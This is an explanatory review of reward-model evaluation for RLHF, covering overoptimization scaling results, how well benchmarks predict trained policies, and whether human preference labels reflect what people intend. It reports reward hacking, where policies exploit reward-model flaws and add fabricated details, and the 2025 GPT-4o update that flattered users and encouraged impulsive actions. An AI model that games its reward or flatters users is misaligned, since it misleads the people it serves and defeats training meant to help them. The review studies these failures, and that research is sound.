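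Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak gold score at nearly the same divergence. Penalizing divergence kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would, but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization pressure when the methods differ.

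Their curves can't show errors that the two reward models share, such as a common taste for confident inventions.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse.

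Later work asked how much pressure a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the qualities of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the divergence and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

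$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the most anyone can do is find the best relevant one among them. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The formula also suggests how far to train, since training much beyond a divergence of $\log(pM)$ adds risk but little possible benefit.

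In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighting of sampled responses, and left human preferences and actual policy training for later work.

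### Predicting results from benchmark scores

Training a policy to test each reward model is expensive, so developers would like to use a benchmark score instead, and such scores often do predict best-of-N performance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to the RewardBench benchmark designed to serve this purpose. About 70% of its roughly 1,870 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, chosen to reduce the risk of leakage. In five areas (factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the reward model should prefer every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one right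 answer over another.

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, mostly tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. Each model's average result had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. The large number of models makes this fairly convincing, although they are not 113 independent cases, because Malik and colleagues trained many of them from a few base models and datasets.

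Results were less predictable when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Very poor reward models improved it less, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similar policies, averaging about the 60.3 that DPO achieves with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different line of models than the policy, hardly improved it. Even a small difference in lineage could be enough. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both built from the Llama 3.1 base model, yet the Tulu policy did badly when trained with a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. Results were also worse when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe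 of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N and of reinforcement learning. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one dataset. They treated each in turn as the true reward, optimised against the other nine, and measured how much of the possible improvement each of the nine delivered. The improvement delivered had a rank correlation with accuracy on RewardBench prompts of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still differ a good deal in how much quality declined under optimisation. Real reward models differ in more than random label errors, so benchmark accuracy may predict less well in practice.

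Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, but it best predicted reinforcement learning results when they compared a very good response with a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy towards highly rated responses. Taking the test responses from the starting policy did not consistently improve the predictions. Calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is unsurprising, because rescaling the scores changes the calibration error but not how the responses rank.

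### When people judge the trained policy

Few studies have asked people to judge the policies that different reward models produce. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did so with nine reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model chose preferred and rejected responses from the same samples, and Frick and colleagues used DPO to train one policy on each set of choices. They then put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

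The best policy scored 1216 and the untrained starting model 1178. On Arena's scale, that gap means the best policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine well-regarded reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. Their policies scored 1172 to 1176, slightly below the starting model but within the margin of error.

Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences from the same website predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation hard to detect. With only nine reward models, the true correlation behind the 0.77 could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 may also be too high, because the best of many measures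 tends to look more predictive than it is.

Two related reward models, Athene 70B and Athene 8B, also account for much of the correlation. Both produced highly rated policies, and Frick and several co-authors had helped to build them. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* lists each reward model's accuracy on hard prompts and the Arena score of the resulting policy. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score is 0.71 for all nine reward models but 0.28 without the Athene pair.

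Using a reward model related to the policy seems to have mattered less here than in Malik and colleagues' experiments. A reward model based on InternLM2 7B improved the Llama policy, while Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B did not. A mismatch may matter less with DPO, because the reward model only ranked responses sampled in advance and did not score new ones as the policy changed.

### Equal scores, opposite results

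In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. On pairs from RewardBench 2, for example, they scored 88.5% and 87.9%. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent benchmarks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

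The two reward models' stated reasons for their choices might have provided a warning. In one illustration, a reward model correctly picks a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points without becoming kinder. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasoning behind each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reasoning behind correct verdicts failed this check 59% of the time for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B.

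Lai and colleagues report that ordinary accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning also passed, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures appear to rest on seven reward models, and the low correlations depend heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. For the other six, whose results they list in full, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with training results at 0.81, not far below the 0.90 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore ranked those six fairly well but failed to flag the disastrous result from RRM-32B, which is the kind of case a developer would most want to catch. The stricter measure needs testing on more reward models, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and because written reasons may not reveal what actually determined a verdict.

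Other claims have even less evidence behind them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which of two good answers meets a particular user's needs, and calls accuracy on this benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With only six models, it has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Two earlier benchmarks had lower correlations on the same six models, but none of the three ranks reward models reliably enough to guide a choice between them.

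| Study | Reward models | Use | Judge of the outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N; reinforcement learning | Another reward model | 0.75; 0.61 (ranks) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | People | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Nine benchmarks | Levels off |
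| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16; reinforcement learning | A language model | 0.26; 0.37 (ranks) |

The correlations are not directly comparable because the studies used different policies, benchmarks and ranges of reward models. Only Frick and colleagues measured how much people liked the trained policies.

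### A trial whose early measures missed the harm

Asking people is not a complete safeguard either. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and had to start restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

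The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately had not revealed their combined effect. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much harm the new reward caused.

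Before the release, OpenAI had run a kind of policy experiment, a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new version. Its standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured flattery. It released the model on the strength of the evaluations and the trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

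The user trial had the same weakness as an overidentification test in which every source shares an error. The new reward depended on whether users liked an answer, and the trial measured much the same thing. If people tend to like flattery at first, both will score it highly, even if those people would not want a flattering assistant on reflection. For a more independent measure, OpenAI could have had experts check whether the advice was sound, or asked users weeks later whether it had served them well. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

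### Is a reward model only a training target?

Frick and colleagues argue that, in principle, a reward model should be judged only by the performance of the language model trained with it. On this view, the scores need not measure anyone's preferences, just as a good teacher need not give perfectly accurate marks.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically for looking beyond accuracy. Reinforcement learning increases the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If the policy's usual responses all have nearly the same score, training has almost no basis for favoring some over others. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores.

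For example, suppose a reward model scores responses A, B, C and D at 0, 0.01, 0.99 and 1, which is the correct order. If a policy produces A and B equally often, the variance of its scores is 0.000025. If another policy produces B and C equally often, the variance is 0.24, nearly 10,000 times as large. Other things being equal, the lower bound on training time is then about 21 times as long for the first policy, even though the reward model's accuracy is perfect. Multiplying every score by ten would raise both variances without changing their ratio.

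A less accurate reward model can therefore produce faster improvement if it gives widely different scores to the responses that the policy actually produces. Razin and colleagues prove this for simplified policies and report supporting experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In some experiments, training on a proxy reward even led to better results than training on the true reward. Their theorem concerns the speed of training, which helps only when the policy is moving in the right direction. A reward model that scores flattering answers far above blunt ones would also have high variance, and training on it would quickly make the policy more flattering.

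For the same mathematical reason, it is risky to judge a reward model by a single trial. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one starting policy may not be the best for another, because different policies give different responses. Malik and colleagues saw something similar when the choice between closely related base models determined whether training succeeded. Frick and colleagues caution that their results apply to one base model and one training method. A good outcome is evidence about a particular combination of reward model, starting policy, prompts and training method. A developer who changes any of these has to predict the outcome again.

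Some faults do seem to carry over from one model to another. Wang, Du and colleagues, for example, found fabricated details in all three model families they trained. A developer may therefore learn more from a trial about which faults a reward model encourages than about how much it will improve the next policy. But finding a fault requires knowing what the reward model overrates, which the results alone may not reveal. Altered responses, like the padded answers in the last section, can help identify it.

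Developers can test whether a reward model's results hold for other starting models by training several starting models on each of several reward models. If the same reward model produces the best policy every time, its advantage probably doesn't depend on the starting model. If the ranking changes from one starting model to another, the developer has to test each pairing separately. People who took no part in producing the reward data should judge the outcomes. Detecting a true win rate of 55% would again take about 780 independent judgments. Three reward models and three starting models produce nine trained policies, so comparing each policy with its own starting model would take about 7,000 judgments in total, fewer than Frick and colleagues collected in six days.

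## Do the recorded choices show what people intended?

Almost every test so far has treated people's choices as the target to predict. Suppose people reliably choose an assistant that praises their business plans over one that points out the flaws. Their choices may fit the Bradley-Terry model, their ratings may agree with their comparisons, and a reward model that scores praise highly may correctly predict what new judges will choose. The policy trained on it may also win a vote among users. None of this shows whether those users, on reflection, want praise for a bad plan. Their intended preference is what they would want an AI system to do on reflection, and a reward model can predict their choices perfectly and still get that preference wrong.

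### When choices are a poor guide

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two match. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, we have no reason to think they differ. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may only be confused about the risk. In surveys, workers on average thought their employer's stock was safer than a diversified fund.

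Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances that make a gap between what people choose and what they intend more likely. People may accept a default without really choosing, face complex options, have little experience of the results, be the target of marketing, or weigh costs and benefits that come at different times. Someone who judges a long technical answer from an AI system is in at least two of these situations, since the answer is complex and the judge rarely finds out whether the advice worked.

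Defaults can have a very large effect on what people choose. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. In a lecture, Laibson (2010) gave figures for a typical firm: 40% join if they must sign up, 50% if signing up only takes ticking a box, 70% if they have to choose one way or the other, and 90% if enrolment is automatic. He then asked which of these was the normative preference, a question an economist could not answer just by predicting all four figures correctly.

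Timing causes a similar problem. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort one day and brings a benefit of 6 the next, and a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. A week ahead, she values the task at $-2+3=1$ and plans to do it. When the day comes, she values it at $-4+3=-1$ and puts it off. A structural model can estimate how heavily she discounts the future, but the estimate doesn't show whether to respect her plan or her delay. Beshears and colleagues therefore describe the structural estimation of normative preferences as combining a model of behaviour, which the economist fits to data, with a set of normative axioms that specify which of the model's parameters count. A developer could likewise estimate how much judges reward accuracy and how much they reward praise, and then train only on accuracy, but the comparisons alone could not justify leaving out praise.

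Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid overruling people's choices. Roughly, they rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If a judge picks the praise when tired and the criticism when rested, their criterion ranks neither above the other. They acknowledge that this can leave many options unranked, and they allow for refinements. A developer could discard the tired judgments, for example, but would need a reason to trust the rested ones more.

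### Longer sessions and unhappier users

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a well-meaning company can misjudge what its users want by relying on their behaviour. They imagine a company that wants to make its platform's users happy but can only see how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the current post or video, and a forward-looking side, which decides whether to visit at all.

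After each item, the forward-looking side still wants more with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, each item is worth $v$ on average, and after that items are worth nothing. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, at a cost of $W$. With probability $p$, an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. A session therefore starts with an average of $1/(1-q)$ items that the user wants, followed by an average of $p/(1-p)$ that they don't. If the user visits, the expected session length $T$ and utility $S$ are

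$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away.

Let $v=3$ and $W=1$. Content with $q=2/3$ and $p=0$ keeps people for three items on average and gives them a utility of 6. Content with $q=p=1/2$ also keeps them for three items on average, but gives them a utility of only 3. The platform can't tell the two apart by average session length. The next table shows what happens when the platform keeps $q$ at 1/2 but makes its content harder to stop consuming.

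| Chance that an item hooks the user ($p$) | Average items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Each increase up to 0.8 lengthens sessions and makes users worse off. If the platform ran a randomised experiment at each step and measured session length, it would keep concluding that it was on the right track until users abruptly quit.

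Content that appeals to impulse can be good for people. Suppose that the value of an item also rises with $p$, from 3 when $p=0$ towards 5 as $p$ approaches 1. Users are then best off at $p=0.5$, where their utility is 5. Sessions are longest at about $p=0.88$, where utility is again zero. A developer who penalised all moreish content would also make users worse off.

The model is simple, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the forward-looking side's preferences are what the person really wants. The model applies more directly to an assistant trained on its users' behaviour, such as how long they keep chatting, than to one trained on paid comparisons. In the model, the forward-looking side decides whether to visit, so return visits provide some information that session length does not. But they show only that people expect some benefit, not how large it is.

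### Answers with no opinion behind them

People may sometimes have no preference, although so far we have assumed that they have one which their choices may misrepresent. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

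*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the judgments used to train AI systems and distinguishes four kinds of response.

| Response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different answers to the same question | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
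| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | Answers that make no sense, or depend on the order of the options | Fix the task or screen the judges |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Similar answers at different times and in different wordings | Train on it |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat a question, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks will reveal that judges understand the question differently, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can each answer consistently. The developer has to interview the judges or compare how different groups respond to particular items to find this out.

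Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets. In PRISM, they compared scores the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges, and 136 of 683 pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

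These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their view of where a preference is plausible. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But people in PRISM scored each response beside others, and the same plain greeting may have seemed better beside a strange reply than beside a warm one.

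The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In four other pairs, they judged one prompt clearly worse, but people rated it more than 15 points less harmful than the milder one in 7.9% of cases.

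Rewording affected the average rating more in some pairs of prompts than in others. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49 because the changes cancelled out. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65. A larger sample would not remove that difference. However, the first reactor prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second doesn't, so some people may have had a reason to rate the first as more harmful.

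Li and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to add two separate results together. In the detailed results, using only the more consistent half of the annotators flips 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half flips 11. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a small change in the panel can easily change the majority. It would help to know how many labels flip when a random half of the annotators is removed.

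"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as child harm, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. Someone who gives every prompt on the theme 100 counts as very consistent, while someone who gives the mildest prompt 10 and the worst 100 counts as less consistent but may be paying attention to the differences. This could also help explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the removed annotators lacked real opinions.

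Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data as a difference in values. For example, people who had experienced more toxicity online rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful. But personal traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, and much of the total variation came from the prompts themselves, so both interpretations remain possible.

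Non-attitudes do the least damage when the resulting choices are random. Suppose 80% of people with a real preference favour the longer answer about South Africa, but 30% of all judges have no preference and choose at random. The longer answer then wins 71% of the time, and the estimated reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90 but keeps its sign. If the judges with no preference always pick the longer answer, it wins 86% of the time and the gap grows to 1.82. The reward model would then learn their habit as if it were a strong preference.

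### Asking the same people again

Direct evidence on repeated judgments is scarce. In the small study mentioned earlier, people repeated their comparisons after only three days. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. By then, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

People's stated preferences had changed little. In 2023, they had each written a few sentences about how an AI system should behave. When they saw their own text again, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it, usually slightly. These figures probably overstate stability, since it is easier to endorse your own words than to write the same thing again. Those who came back may also differ from those who didn't.

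The participants then talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, and another received a description of the participant in its instructions. Kirk and colleagues had trained the third on everyone's 2023 ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings with a method that also learned each person's tastes. On a 100-point scale, people rated the third version 4.3 points above the standard model and the fourth 5.8 points above it. The 2023 ratings therefore still contained useful information about what people liked in 2025. Most of it concerned tastes that people shared, since learning individual tastes added only about 1.5 points.

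Individual answers were less stable, even within a single session. When participants both rated and ranked the four models, the two methods gave the same favourite 69% of the time, against 25% by chance. Measures of behaviour, such as which model participants talked to first or how much they wrote to each one, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

The study also shows why stability isn't enough, since a taste for flattery that lasts two years would pass any repeat test. Another language model scored the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. The two versions trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.46 points higher for specificity. Among responses of similar length, an extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher, and an extra point of specificity with one 4.9 points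 higher. By these estimates, people rewarded both, but they rewarded the added specificity about twice as much as the added sycophancy.

### Which judgment should count?

In a hypothetical example, a developer shows people two responses to their business plans, one full of praise and one critical, and asks about the responses in several ways.

| When the developer asks | Share preferring the praise | Judgment treated as authoritative |
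|---|---|---|
| At once | 70% | The first reaction |
| A week later, same question | 70% | One that lasts |
| A week later, reworded question | 68% | One that doesn't depend on wording |
| After an expert explains the plan's strengths and flaws | 35% | An informed one |
| Six months later | 25% | One made with hindsight |

The first three answers agree, so the preference for praise looks genuine by Ghafouri and colleagues' standards, even though it is uninformed. Repeating and rewording questions can identify answers too unstable to reflect an intention, but can't show that a stable answer reflects one.

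Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. Someone who gives the same answer 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. Rewording a question takes more care than repeating it, because the new version must keep the same meaning. For example, someone could answer yes to "Is this response accurate?" and no to "Is this response accurate and complete?" without being inconsistent.

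Asking people again after they have learned more means giving their informed judgment priority over their first one. This seems reasonable for business advice, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever supplies the information. An expert who dwells on the flaws will push people towards the critical response. People may also tell a researcher that they want criticism because wanting it sounds mature.

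Judging a choice by later satisfaction or regret relies on people's experience of its results. Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to choices that people make after long experience. But later satisfaction depends on luck as well as the quality of the advice. People who received only praise also don't know how they would have fared with criticism. The developer should therefore assign the two responses at random and later compare the satisfaction of everyone in both groups, including people who have stopped using the assistant.

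In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy praise but wish they didn't. The five rows of the table can all be accurate, and a developer who trains on any one of them is choosing which judgment should count.

### Labels from AI judges

When a language model makes the comparisons, its labels are direct evidence only about that model. It may pass a repeat test by giving the same answer every time, even if people would disagree with that answer. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and four conversations, and asked it to rank the conversations as the participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 69% agreement between people's own ratings and rankings.

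GPT-4o also ranked the first conversation it read as best 34% of the time and the last only 15%, although their order was random. It reproduced the overall popularity of the four models with a correlation of 0.99, but it reversed the top two, and a correlation over four points is weak evidence. An AI judge may therefore be useful for broad comparisons but misrepresent individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even close agreement with human labels is meaningless if those labels are non-attitudes.

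### How far the doubts go

For many tasks, people's preferences are clear enough. Hardly anyone needs to reflect before preferring working code to broken code, or an answer in their own language to one they can't read. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and expect the most trouble with questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. Chen and colleagues also found stable differences in what individuals reward in PRISM, which would be surprising if most of the ratings were meaningless.

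Inconsistent answers can also express a real but weak preference. Someone who picks response A 75% of the time has a preference of 1.10 in log-odds, which a random utility model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such answers can be defensible, but worry that the model will treat non-attitudes and responses to wording in the same way. Repeating questions can help separate a weak preference from random choice, since a person's two answers would match 62.5% of the time with this preference and 50% of the time with random choice. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 120 repeated questions, so a developer would have to pool many people or items.

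A harder objection is that intended preferences cannot be observed. An informed judgment or a report of regret is another recorded response, and it can also be careless or depend on how the question is worded. Bernheim similarly argues that attempts to measure well-being directly run into serious conceptual difficulties, and he prefers to define welfare in terms of choice.

This objection rules out a perfect standard, but some standards are better supported than others. A developer can test informed judgments with the same methods used to test first reactions, for example by having two experts independently explain the same business plans. If the share who prefer the praise falls to about 35% whichever expert they hear, the developer has some reason to trust the result. If it falls to 35% with one expert and stays at 65% with the other, the answer depends mostly on who explains the plans.
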